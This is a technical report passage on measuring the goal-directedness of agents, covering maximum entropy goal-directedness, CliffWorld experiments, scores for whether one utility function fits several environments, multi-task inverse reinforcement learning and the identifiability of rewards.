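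MacDermott and colleagues emphasise that the theorem lets an observer find evidence of a goal without waiting for distant outcomes. An agent that is goal-directed towards next week's outcomes must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's, provided that the description of tomorrow includes everything through which the agent affects next week. The drawback is that MEG can't distinguish a means from an end, so an observer who tries several target variables and picks the one with the highest score may well pick the means.

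Researchers can tell a means from an end by changing the environment so that the means no longer leads to the end. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that had to reach a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs. This suggests that the key was mostly a means, though it may also have attracted the model for its own sake, since 75% of the model's non-optimal moves in the grid without a door were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with optimal ones and did not fit utility functions, but a function that assigned value to the key itself would have fitted the first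 grid well and predicted far too many pickups in the second.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that confusing means with ends can do serious harm when a system learns a reward function from people's choices. A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. The paper proves that if people take future benefits into account, a common learning method can assign each state its long-run value instead of its immediate reward.

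Their example has three states. An agent spends a long time in a common state with reward 0, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, reaches a goal with a large reward M, and returns to the common state. If the learned reward function assigns the intermediate state even a twentieth of M, and the wait in the common state is long enough, an agent maximising the learned reward does best by staying in the intermediate state forever. Its true average reward is then −1, the worst possible. This result shows why a function that predicts behaviour well may still be a poor guide to what someone wants, though it is not about MEG.

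### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where wind pushes the agent too far up with probability 0.3. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. They used this reward as the utility function for known-utility MEG, and for unknown-utility MEG they fitted a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units that assigned a utility to each state. The scores are summed over all the agent's moves, so they are much larger than those of a mouse that makes a single choice.

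In the first experiment, the agent chose a random action with probability ε and the best action otherwise:

| ε | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should, because a nearly random agent doesn't look goal-directed under any utility function over states. The gap between the columns is surprisingly large. At ε = 0.1 the agent still makes the best move at least 90% of the time, but its known-utility score is only 2.4, compared with 37.8 for an optimal agent in the second experiment.

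This is probably because the agent is as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas a soft-optimal agent rarely makes mistakes that lose much utility. The agent's falls sharply lower its expected utility, and the soft-optimal model can match that only with a low β. With a low β, the model predicts too many mistakes everywhere. The neural network can assign the cliff a smaller penalty, so a higher β fits. If this explanation is right, a low known-utility score can reflect a poor model of the agent's mistakes even when the agent is clearly heading for the goal.

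In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, along the top row and the back column, and measured an optimal policy for each size:

| Length of goal region | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Known-utility MEG falls by about half from the smallest goal to the largest because larger goals are easier to reach, and reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it, as with the exits to cheese. The score rises slightly from three squares to four, but the paper describes only the general decline.

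Unknown-utility MEG stays high because the agent doesn't use the whole goal region. Maps of where it spends its time show that even with four goal squares, it consistently heads for the same nearby part of the region. A utility function that rewards only that part predicts its route better than the environment's reward does, even though the agent's policy is optimal for the whole region. A higher-scoring function therefore need not be what the agent was trained or designed to pursue.

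In the first row, the unknown-utility score is 34.3, below the 37.8 that the environment's own reward achieves, even though it is supposed to be the maximum over a class of utility functions. A network with 256 hidden units can assign almost any values to 40 squares, including values very close to that reward, so the true maximum should be at least about 37.8. The search must have failed to find it, falling at least 9% short on average. The result also varied more between runs than it did for larger goals.

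MacDermott and colleagues report the mean of several runs with different random starting weights. Each run gives a lower bound, so the highest result would have been a tighter estimate than the mean. An observer who already has a plausible utility function can also score it directly and use that score if it is higher.

### Larger environments

MacDermott and colleagues ran these experiments on a laptop. Each change to the utility function requires a new soft-optimal policy, and computing one exactly means working backwards through every state. This is easy with 40 squares, but a room with 30 on/off switches has more than a billion states. There, the observer would have to estimate the policy and its expected utility by sampling. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable in large environments and leave larger experiments to future work.

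Access to the environment also matters more when the utility function is unknown, because each candidate function predicts different behaviour. If a mouse never enters a corridor, a record of its behaviour doesn't show whether there was cheese at the end, so the observer can't tell whether avoiding the corridor is evidence against wanting cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that other agents make the problem even harder. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious problem if the second mouse adapts its strategy to the first. If the second mouse follows a fixed rule, the observer can treat it as part of the environment and use the same algorithm, although the number of states may still be large.

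One response is to use a measure that is easier to compute. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, generated 10,000 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 4 actions. They computed optimal policies for half of them and chose random policies for the other half, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy and used its confidence as a measure of goal-directedness. The most informative feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state. A trained classifier avoids a new search for each agent, but it doesn't produce a utility function, so it can't be used to check whether an agent has the same goal in two environments.

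Later work has mostly measured something other than MEG. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which shares an author with the MEG paper, criticises MEG and similar measures for not separating an agent's goal-directedness from its capabilities. Arghal and colleagues cite MEG but don't compute it. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a larger MEG experiment, so it is unclear how far a neural-network search would fall short of the true maximum outside a 40-square grid.

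## Comparing one shared utility with a separate utility for each environment

Fitting a utility function to an agent's behaviour in CliffWorld shows what goal the agent might have there. To test whether an agent keeps the same goal across environments, an observer can fit its behaviour in all of them twice, once with a shared utility function and once with a separate one for each environment.

### The shared fit and the separate fit

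Both fits use the gain over uniform guessing on which MEG is based. In environment e, a utility function U with rationality parameter β has the gain

$$G_e(U,\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi_e^{U,\beta}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here π_e is the agent's policy in that environment, and π_e with the superscripts U and β is the soft-optimal policy there. The observer gives each environment a weight w_e, and the weights sum to 1. In the coloured rooms from the first section, each room has a weight of one half.

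The shared fit is the best average gain that one U and one β can achieve. For the separate fit, the observer chooses U and β afresh in each environment:

$$F_{\text{shared}}=\max_{U,\beta}\sum_e w_e\,G_e(U,\beta)\qquad\qquad F_{\text{separate}}=\sum_e w_e\,\max_{U,\beta}\,G_e(U,\beta)$$

The difference between the shared fit and the separate fit is how much fit, in nats, is lost by requiring one utility function for all environments. The unification score is the shared fit divided by the separate fit.

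The shared fit can never exceed the separate fit, because the best shared U and β are also available to the separate search in every environment, and it replaces them only with a pair that predicts better. The two fits are equal when one pair is best in every environment. Neither fit can be negative, just as MEG cannot, so the score lies between 0 and 1. If the separate fit is zero, the shared fit is also zero and the score is undefined.

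These limits apply to the true maxima, which a neural-network search can fail to reach, as happened in CliffWorld. If the shared fit is higher than the separate one, the separate search has failed. The observer can fix this by restarting the separate search in each environment from the shared solution.

Each coloured room offers one choice between two outcomes, so a utility function and a β together amount to a forecast of how often the mouse takes the cheese. The best single forecast for both rooms is the mouse's average frequency across them. That gives the following results, in nats per choice:

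| Agent | Cheese, red / blue | Best shared forecast | Shared fit | Separate fit | Gap | Unification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Z | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.106 | 0.024 | 0.77 |

For Y, the best shared forecast is 50/50, so a single goal does no better than guessing. For Z, the shared forecast of 0.7 is too low in the red room and too high in the blue one. It still gains 0.167 nats over guessing in the red room, but does very slightly worse than guessing in the blue room. Z's score of 0.77 therefore averages over two rooms, and the shared goal is useful in only one of them.

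### The same comparison in terms of MEG

The shared and separate fits are both already cases of MEG. MacDermott and colleagues don't use their definitions to compare environments, so the following derivation is new to this report.

We can combine the rooms into one model, in which a random variable E determines the room and room e has probability w_e. The mouse sees the wall colour and chooses, and the target variable T is what it gets. This is an ordinary Markov decision process whose random starting state includes the colour.

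When T is the only target variable for MEG, the utility function can depend on cheese and water but not on the room. MEG compares the mouse with the most random policy at each level of expected utility, which is averaged over the rooms. This average imposes a single constraint, so the same β applies in both rooms. MEG for T is therefore the shared fit, since neither the utility function nor β varies by room.

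Next, compute MEG with T and E together as target variables. A function of both can assign cheese one value in the red room and another in the blue room, so it is really a separate utility function for each room. There is still only one β, but the observer can make the utilities in a room larger or smaller, which has the same effect as changing β in that room. MEG for T and E is therefore the separate fit, and

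$$\text{unification score}=\frac{\mathrm{MEG}_{T}}{\mathrm{MEG}_{T,E}}$$

The second step relies on a target variable that the mouse can't affect, since it doesn't choose the colour of the room. MEG allows such variables, as in the example of the mouse that always fetched whatever a light signalled. If the observer treats the two states of the light as two environments, that mouse has a unification score of 0. The score doesn't distinguish between E as a circumstance and E as an instruction, and an observer who lets the "shared" utility function depend on E has computed the separate fit twice.

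The mouse must be able to tell the rooms apart, because MEG lets the model's predictions vary only with what the agent observes. If the mouse is flawless in one room and erratic in the other, MEG for T and E approaches the separate fit but doesn't reach it, because utilities would have to be infinitely larger in the room where it is flawless. Otherwise, everything established about MEG still holds. The score doesn't depend on the units of utility, and an observer can compute it by running the unknown-utility algorithm twice on the combined model.

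### Uneven competence

Z prefers cheese in both rooms and loses 0.23 of its score only because the preference is weaker in the blue room. This may seem harsh, since if the blue room is dim, Z could want cheese just as much there but find it less often. The obvious remedy is to share the utility function between rooms but let β differ. With cheese worth 1 and water 0, a β of 1.39 in the red room and 0.41 in the blue room reproduces Z's behaviour exactly and raises its score to 1.

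If the remedy also lets β change sign, the measure no longer distinguishes one goal from two opposite habits. Y then fits perfectly as a mouse that wants cheese, with a β of 1.39 in the red room and −1.39 in the blue one, and its score rises from 0 to 1. This error is easy to make by accident because MEG for a known utility function always uses the best β of either sign. Computing MEG for "wants cheese" in each room and averaging the results gives 0.193 for Y, the same as for X.

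Requiring β to be zero or more in every room prevents this, but it doesn't bring Y back to 0. The observer can still describe Y as wanting cheese in the red room and choosing at random in the blue one, which keeps the whole gain from the red room and gives up the gain from the blue one. That is half of the separate fit:

| Rule for β | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| One β for both rooms | 1 | 0 | 0.77 |
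| A different β in each room, never negative | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A different β in each room, with either sign | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If β can differ between environments but can't be negative, an agent's score is at least the share of the separate utilities' fit that comes from its most predictable environment. With ten equally weighted and equally predictable environments, this minimum is 0.1. With only two, it is 0.5, so a score of 0.6 in that case would be poor evidence of a single goal.

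A free β also makes the test rather weak when there are only two outcomes, because the utility function then determines only which outcome is better. The test is stronger with three outcomes. Suppose a mouse in the red room chooses cheese 60% of the time, water 30% and nothing 10%. If it has the same preferences in the blue room but follows them less reliably, with frequencies of 47%, 33% and 19%, a lower β accounts for the change and the score is 1. If it instead chooses cheese 60% of the time in the blue room, water 10% and nothing 30%, cheese is still its favourite but the order of the other two is reversed. No choice of β can account for this reversal, and the score is 0.74.

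Whether uneven competence should count as disunity depends on what the observer wants to know. An observer predicting how often Z will take cheese in a green room should use a single β, because the difference between 0.8 and 0.6 makes that prediction less certain. β should be allowed to differ if the aim is to learn what Z will try to get. Reporting both scores is better than choosing one, since readers can tell from 0.77 and 1 together that Z's preference varies in strength but not in direction.

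The observer cannot tell from either score why the preference is weaker without evidence about the mouse's abilities from outside the two rooms. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* takes this approach and measures the relevant capabilities separately. If eyesight tests showed that Z could do no better than 0.6 in the blue room's light, its behaviour there would not be evidence of a weaker desire.

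An observer could also set the mouse's competence in each room before fitting a utility function. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, where they infer one reward function from several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator has a declared level of suboptimality, which rules out some reward functions, and the method keeps those consistent with every demonstrator. Declaring competence in advance would stop an observer from explaining away Y's trips to the water as random behaviour, but the result would depend on the declared levels being right.

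### Weights and weak preferences

Environments of different sizes can distort the score because gains add up over an agent's decisions. Suppose each visit to the red room now involves ten choices between cheese and water, laid out along a corridor, while the blue room still has one. Y takes cheese with probability 0.8 at each of the ten choices and with probability 0.2 in the blue room. If the observer adds up the gains from one visit to each room, the red choices outnumber the blue one, and the best shared forecast for cheese is 0.75. Y's unification score is then 0.65, although its habits are as opposed as before. Pooling trials from both rooms has the same effect if one room has ten times as many.

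Averaging the gain per decision within each environment, and then averaging over environments, brings Y back to 0. An observer who expects the agent to spend nearly all its time in corridors may instead want corridors to dominate the score. In either case, the observer should choose the weights by deciding which environments matter, and should report those weights, because the score means little without them.

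The ratio is also unreliable for agents that are close to random. It is 1 for a mouse that takes cheese 51% of the time in both rooms, but 0 for one that takes it 51% of the time in one room and 49% in the other. Both mice are barely goal-directed, with a separate fit of only 0.0002 nats, so it matters little whether one utility function explains their behaviour in both rooms.

With a finite record, even a mouse that tosses a coin in both rooms gets a score, often an extreme one. It looks unified if it happens to take the cheese slightly more than half the time in both rooms, and divided if it takes it slightly more than half the time in one room and slightly less in the other. With long records of equal length, about 20% of such mice score above 0.9 and another 20% below 0.1. Recording more choices doesn't help, because the shared and separate fits shrink together and their ratio stays just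 as variable. An observer should therefore check that the separate fit is clearly above what chance would produce before calculating the ratio.

Short records also lower the scores of agents with real preferences, because the separate fit has more freedom to match chance patterns in the data. X's true score is 1, but with ten choices in each room its score would average about 0.87. One remedy is to penalize the separate fit for its extra parameters. Another is to test whether the loss from sharing is larger than chance would explain. With one extra parameter, the usual likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level requires a total loss of about 1.9 nats. Z's loss is 0.024 nats per choice, so it typically takes about 80 choices, or 40 in each room, to reach that threshold.

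### Predicting a room left out of the fit

The shared fit uses data from every room, so it shows only that one goal can summarise behaviour that the observer has already seen. A stricter test is to fit the utility function and β in one room and use them to predict the other. The table gives the resulting gain over guessing, in nats per choice:

| Agent | Fit in red, predict blue | Fit in blue, predict red |
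|---|---|---|
| X | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Y | −0.639 | −0.639 |
| Z | −0.085 | 0.101 |

Unlike the gains from the shared fit, these gains can be negative, because the observer can't switch to a forecast of one half after seeing the new room. Y's loss is more than three times X's gain because the model assigns a high probability to Y taking cheese in the blue room, but Y does so only one time in five.

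Z's results show why the observer should run the test in both directions. A model fitted in the red room does worse than guessing in the blue room, but a model fitted in the blue room predicts the red room fairly well. Both forecasts are off by 0.2, but the first is overconfident and the second is too cautious, and the score penalises overconfidence more. An observer who ran only the first test might conclude that Z's goal doesn't carry over between rooms, although Z prefers cheese in both.

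The observer can separate a change of goal from a change of competence by carrying over only the utility function and refitting β in the new room, without allowing negative values of β. X still gains 0.193 in the blue room, Z now gains 0.020, and Y gains nothing. The observer should fit β on some trials in the new room and score the prediction on others, so that fitting doesn't inflate the score. With more than two environments, the observer can leave out each one in turn, although an environment is a weak test if rival goals predict the same behaviour in it.

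This test partly addresses a weakness that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge in MEG. MEG measures prediction only in the situations an agent reaches, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if a difference in one early action leads them to different situations.

For example, imagine a house with two wings, each containing ten successive choices between cheese and water. Two mice would always take cheese in the left wing and choose at random, with equal odds, in the right wing. One mouse turns left at the entrance and the other turns right. The first has a MEG of 6.9 nats for what it eats and drinks, and the second has a MEG of zero, although they behave differently at only one of the 21 decision points.

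If the observer places each mouse in both wings and treats the wings as two environments, the mice get the same unification score, which is 0.38 with a single β and equal weights. The observer then decides which situations count, whereas with MEG alone the mouse's first turn determines them. A mouse's choices can still determine which situations count within a wing, if they lead to different parts of it.

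Leaving out a room also tests directly for what MacDermott and colleagues call true goals, which keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change. Brown and Young's experiment with coloured shapes came close to this, but they did not fit separate rankings to compare with the shared ones.

### What multi-task inverse reinforcement learning shares

IRL researchers have compared shared and separate reward functions for another purpose. In multi-task IRL, an observer has demonstrations of several tasks and wants to learn a reward function for each from less data than fitting each one separately would need. The researchers usually assume that the rewards differ and ask how much the tasks can still share.

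*Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) includes both extremes in its comparison. It uses a 9 by 9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver, and three reward functions that differ only in how they value the two metals: one favours silver, one gold, and one both. Each task served in turn as the target, and the learner saw 1 to 100 demonstrations of the target task and 1,000 of each of the other two.

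One baseline fitted the target task alone. Another pooled all the demonstrations as if they came from a single task. Gleave and Habryka's own method gave each task its own weights θ_i, but added a penalty proportional to the squared distance from the average weights:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta_i-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

Setting λ to zero fits each task separately, while a very large λ forces all the tasks to share one reward function. Of the values tried, an intermediate one, 0.1, worked best. The model has no separate β, so the size of the weights also represents competence, and the penalty pulls the tasks' levels of competence together as well as their goals.

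Gleave and Habryka's method found a near-optimal policy after two demonstrations of the target task, while the separate fit needed 50 or more. The pooled fit never earned a positive reward on the tasks that favoured only one metal. It did well on the task that favoured both, because a policy that seeks either metal is nearly optimal there. This last result shows why their scores, which measure how much reward a policy earns when it optimises the inferred function, can't serve as unification scores. A policy can earn plenty of reward by seeking gold when the demonstrator would have sought silver, so a pooled function can score well and still predict the demonstrator's choices badly.

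*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) uses a softer form of sharing. Its model draws each task's reward function from a common distribution and infers both that distribution and the individual functions. Tasks therefore tend towards certain rewards without having to share one reward function. Each task also has its own β, drawn from another common distribution. Applied to Z, this would be a compromise between using one β everywhere and fitting β freely in each environment, since the model could lower β in the blue room but would assign a low probability to very unusual values.

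Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf compared this model with one that assumed a single reward function for all tasks, using one 50-step demonstration per task in randomly generated environments. They again measured how much utility the resulting policies lost compared with optimal ones. As they added tasks, their own model's policies improved, while those of the single-reward model slowly got worse, as one would expect from a shared fit when the goals differ. They also call the exponential rule for choices "rather awkward and hard to justify", and offer a second model that starts from a prior belief about how close to optimal the demonstrator is.

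Other methods sort demonstrations into groups and fit one reward function per group. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues (2011) fix the number of groups in advance, while Choi and Kim (2012) infer it from the data. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) combines this grouping with the maximum entropy model in a single optimisation.

If a mouse usually takes cheese in five rooms and water in five others, its unification score is 0, but grouping can reveal that two utility functions would be enough for all ten rooms. The groups don't necessarily correspond to different goals, though. Arora and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that sorts onions, where the expert had several ways of detecting and removing blemished ones. An agent with one goal and two techniques could therefore end up with two reward functions.

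Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a separate reward function for each agent but use a few common functions across all agents. They assume that the logarithms of each agent's choice probabilities, measured relative to a reference action, are weighted sums of these functions, with different weights for each agent. The method can therefore infer what an agent would want in states that agent never visited, as long as other agents with related preferences visited them.

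The experiments compared the method with separate fits, pooled fits and a version with four groups, in a navigation task, a driving task and a simulated recommender system. Each was scored by the correlation between inferred and true rewards. In states that an agent had not visited, the method's shared building blocks gave the highest correlation in all three domains at every amount of data tested. With 128 agents in the recommender system, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.18 for separate fits and 0.35 for the four groups. The pooled fits did poorly because they ignored the differences between agents.

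Building utilities from the same component functions is a much weaker condition than sharing a goal. Allowing negative weights on those functions repeats the error of letting β change sign, because one function with a positive weight in the red room and a negative weight in the blue room would reproduce Y exactly.

Tran and colleagues also ran a test similar to leaving out a room. They inferred rewards from behaviour in the original recommender system, then changed the system to offer each user less of their favourite genre. They computed new policies from the inferred rewards and compared them with the true optimum. The return from their method stayed roughly level as the change pushed users into less familiar states. The return from separate fits fell by about 17 percentage points for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of time spent in those states. However, the researchers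 gave each simulated user a fixed reward function, so the test shows how well a method recovers a goal known to be constant, whereas a trained agent's goal may not be constant.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides the reward into a part that is the same in every task, such as a driver's concern for pedestrians, and a part specific to the task, such as parking the car. The observer knows the task-specific part and has to infer the shared part. This is a useful model for an agent with a standing goal and changing assignments, which would otherwise get a lower unification score for following its assignments. The model requires someone to write down the task-specific part correctly. Amin and colleagues score their method by how often it surprises a person with a poor choice.

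Some recent systems give the learner a task label or have it infer one. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train one controller for chemical reactors, using a hidden variable to distinguish operating modes. That variable has the same role as E in the combined model, so a good fit would not show that the modes share a goal.

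The same difficulty affects the closest published comparison, in *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026). *GRACE* uses a language model to write reward functions as code and improves them by repeated mutation and selection. In BabyAI, a set of small mazes with instructions in simple English, it evolved a separate reward function for each of 20 levels, and then a single function for all the levels together. The separate functions and the shared one all reached an accuracy of 1.0, which looks like a perfect unification score.

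However, the single function reads the instruction for each level, so it can reward going to a red ball in one level and opening a door in another. The accuracy measures whether the function gives higher values to an expert's states than to an untrained agent's, and in BabyAI the researchers counted only the last state of each expert run as a success. A function can therefore pass this test without predicting any of the moves that led to that state. To turn the experiment into a unification score, the researchers would have to remove the instruction from the single function and score both versions on how well they predict the expert's actions. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published such a comparison as a measure of goal-directedness for a trained agent.

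## What behaviour in several environments reveals about the utility function

A utility function that predicts an agent's behaviour well in every environment may still not be the agent's goal, because other functions may predict the same behaviour equally well. IRL researchers call a reward function identifiable if the data rule out all others, except those that differ only in harmless ways, such as by an added constant. Data from a single environment are almost never enough for this, and adding environments helps only if they differ in the right ways.

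### Many rewards for one policy

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out exactly which reward functions could have produced a soft-optimal agent's behaviour in one environment. They assume the observer knows the environment, β and the agent's full policy, which gives every action a nonzero probability. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. The value of a state, v(s), is the soft maximum of its Q-values, roughly how much reward the agent can expect from that state onwards.

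Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can choose any values at all, one number per state, and still find a reward function that reproduces the policy exactly:

$$R(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The formula comes from rearranging the soft-optimal rule, under which the log-probability of an action, divided by β, equals its Q-value minus the value of the state. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the Q-value leaves the immediate reward.

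With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 40 numbers. A policy has only 30 free numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must sum to one. The other 10 numbers are the state values, one per state, and the behaviour doesn't constrain them. Setting them all to zero makes the reward proportional to log π, which rewards the agent for doing what it already does.

This freedom exists because an agent doesn't care when it receives a reward, as long as the total is the same. Suppose a mouse can press a left or a right lever, and each lever opens a box on its side containing cheese worth 1. With β = 1 and no discounting, the mouse presses each lever half the time. Now suppose that pressing the left lever is worth 2 in itself, while eating in the left box is worth −1. Each side still yields a total of 1, so the mouse still presses each lever half the time.

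In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues described a way to change an agent's rewards without changing its choices, which they called potential-based reward shaping. Each state is given a number, its potential. Whenever the agent moves, the potential of the state it enters is added to its reward and the potential of the state it leaves is subtracted. Along any route, these amounts cancel except for the potentials of the first and last states, which don't affect the agent's choices.

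The cancellation can fail when the environment changes. If an experimenter swaps the wires so that the left lever opens the right box, a mouse that only cares about cheese still presses each lever half the time. Under the shaped reward, the left lever now yields 2 + 1 = 3 and the right lever −1, so the model predicts the mouse will press the left lever 98% of the time. This happens because the bonus is attached to the lever. A bonus for entering the left box would have moved with the box, and the prediction would have stayed at one half. As Rawat and Rust explain, two reward functions that fit the same behaviour perfectly can therefore predict different behaviour in a new environment.

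Restricting what the reward may depend on rules out some of the rewards that would explain the behaviour. If it can depend only on what the mouse eats, for example, it can't include a bonus for pressing a lever. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which one environment is enough to recover a reward that depends only on the state, if such a reward exists. But the observer needs another reason for the restriction, since the behaviour can be explained just as well without it.

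### Two environments can rule out a shared reward

In the lever example, swapping the wires also settles which of the two reward functions is right. If the mouse still presses each lever half the time, the shaped reward is wrong. Cao and colleagues generalise this to any two environments with the same states and actions but different rules or discount factors. A shared reward must satisfy the formula in both, so the two versions have to agree for every state and action:

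$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s'\mid s,a)\,v_1(s')=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+v_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s'\mid s,a)\,v_2(s')$$

The observer knows everything here except the values v₁ and v₂. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same in both. They prove that, for such a pair, at most one reward function is consistent with both policies, up to an added constant.

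The shared fit is informative because there may be no such reward. Some reward function always fits behaviour in one environment perfectly, so a perfect fit there shows nothing about the agent, but a perfect fit across two environments is usually impossible. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, the condition above consists of 40 equations, one for each state and action, with only 20 unknown values.

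Counting free numbers leads to the same conclusion. Two unrelated policies have 60 between them. A shared reward has 40, but one is a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, so two policies must satisfy 60 − 39 = 21 conditions to share a reward. An agent with one goal satisfies them automatically, but two unrelated policies almost never would. A third environment adds another 30 conditions, and letting β differ between two environments removes only one.

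The test is much weaker when the agent has few actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, two policies have 20 free numbers and a shared reward has 19, so the policies have to satisfy only one condition to share a reward. Two unrelated policies could come close to doing so by chance. These counts assume that the reward can depend on both state and action. A reward that depends only on a few target variables has fewer free numbers, so policies must satisfy more conditions to share it.

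The environments also shouldn't be too similar. If two environments follow the same rules, one reward can explain the agent's behaviour in both only if that behaviour is identical. This is a strict test, with 30 conditions in the example, and Y fails it in the coloured rooms. But as long as the cheese stays on the left, the mouse that always turns left would pass as easily as one that wants cheese. The second environment then shows whether the behaviour repeats, but gives no further information about the reward.

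Real data will never satisfy all the equations exactly, even if the agent has one goal, because the observer must estimate the policies from a finite record. The theorem therefore can't replace the unification score. Cao and colleagues also warn that when two environments are barely value-distinguishing, small errors in the estimated policies can greatly change the reward the equations yield.

### Checking whether the environments differ enough

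It is hard to tell from the definition whether two environments are value-distinguishing. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent condition that a computer can check. The equations are written as a matrix with one column for each unknown value, and the computer calculates the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent columns. The reward is identifiable if and only if the rank is one less than the number of columns, since the constant is always undetermined. With 10 states and two environments, there are 20 columns, so the rank has to be 19.

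This condition often holds. Rolland and colleagues generated random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. The condition also held in a grid of 100 squares where the agent slipped to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. This small change was enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

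When the observer has only estimated the environment's rules, the calculated rank can be misleading, because tiny errors can make dependent columns look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix to clear a margin that grows with the estimation error.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can identify the reward when the state includes something that changes independently of the agent's actions. Suppose the state includes wall colour. A mouse might enjoy red rooms more than blue ones, but if it can't choose its room, this enjoyment never affects what it does. The missing information is mostly harmless, because it doesn't help to predict behaviour in other rooms where the mouse can't choose the colour either. It would matter if the experimenter opened a door between a red room and a blue one.

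### Predicting a new environment without knowing the reward

An observer can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment without identifying a unique reward, as long as all the remaining candidate rewards lead to the same prediction there. Rolland and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when watching the agent in the new environment would not narrow the candidates further, and they give a rank condition for checking it in advance.

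One experiment used a grid with wind, where the state includes the wind's direction and the agent can't influence it. The reward was therefore not identifiable. An agent trained on observations of experts in four environments with different wind patterns nonetheless behaved optimally under new patterns, and adding a fifth expert brought no improvement.

The second test used an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls at random. The matrix for two environments had a rank of 552, below the 799 needed for identification. Even so, every reward that fitted both environments gave the right behaviour in a third, where productivity was far more volatile. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, such as sales and the firm's stock of capital, they could recover it exactly. Choosing target variables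 for MEG has the same effect, and in both cases the quality of the result depends on which features are chosen.

Rawat and Rust cite similar results from economics, where Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) show that data can determine some predictions about changed circumstances even when they don't determine the reward. Other predictions depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

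The unification score can be well defined even when the goal is not, because the shared fit is a maximum and has the same value however many utility functions reach it. Having several such functions matters when an observer picks one and uses it in a new environment.

For example, suppose that in every room a mouse has seen, the cheese lies in a yellow corner and the opposite corner is white and empty. The mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. With β = 1, any utility function in which cheese and yellow together are worth 1.39 predicts this perfectly. Each of these functions gains 0.193 nats over guessing in every room, so the unification score is 1 whichever one the observer picks. They disagree when the experimenter puts the cheese in the white corner and leaves the yellow one empty:

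| Utility of cheese | Utility of yellow corner | Predicted probability of going to the cheese, old rooms | New room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

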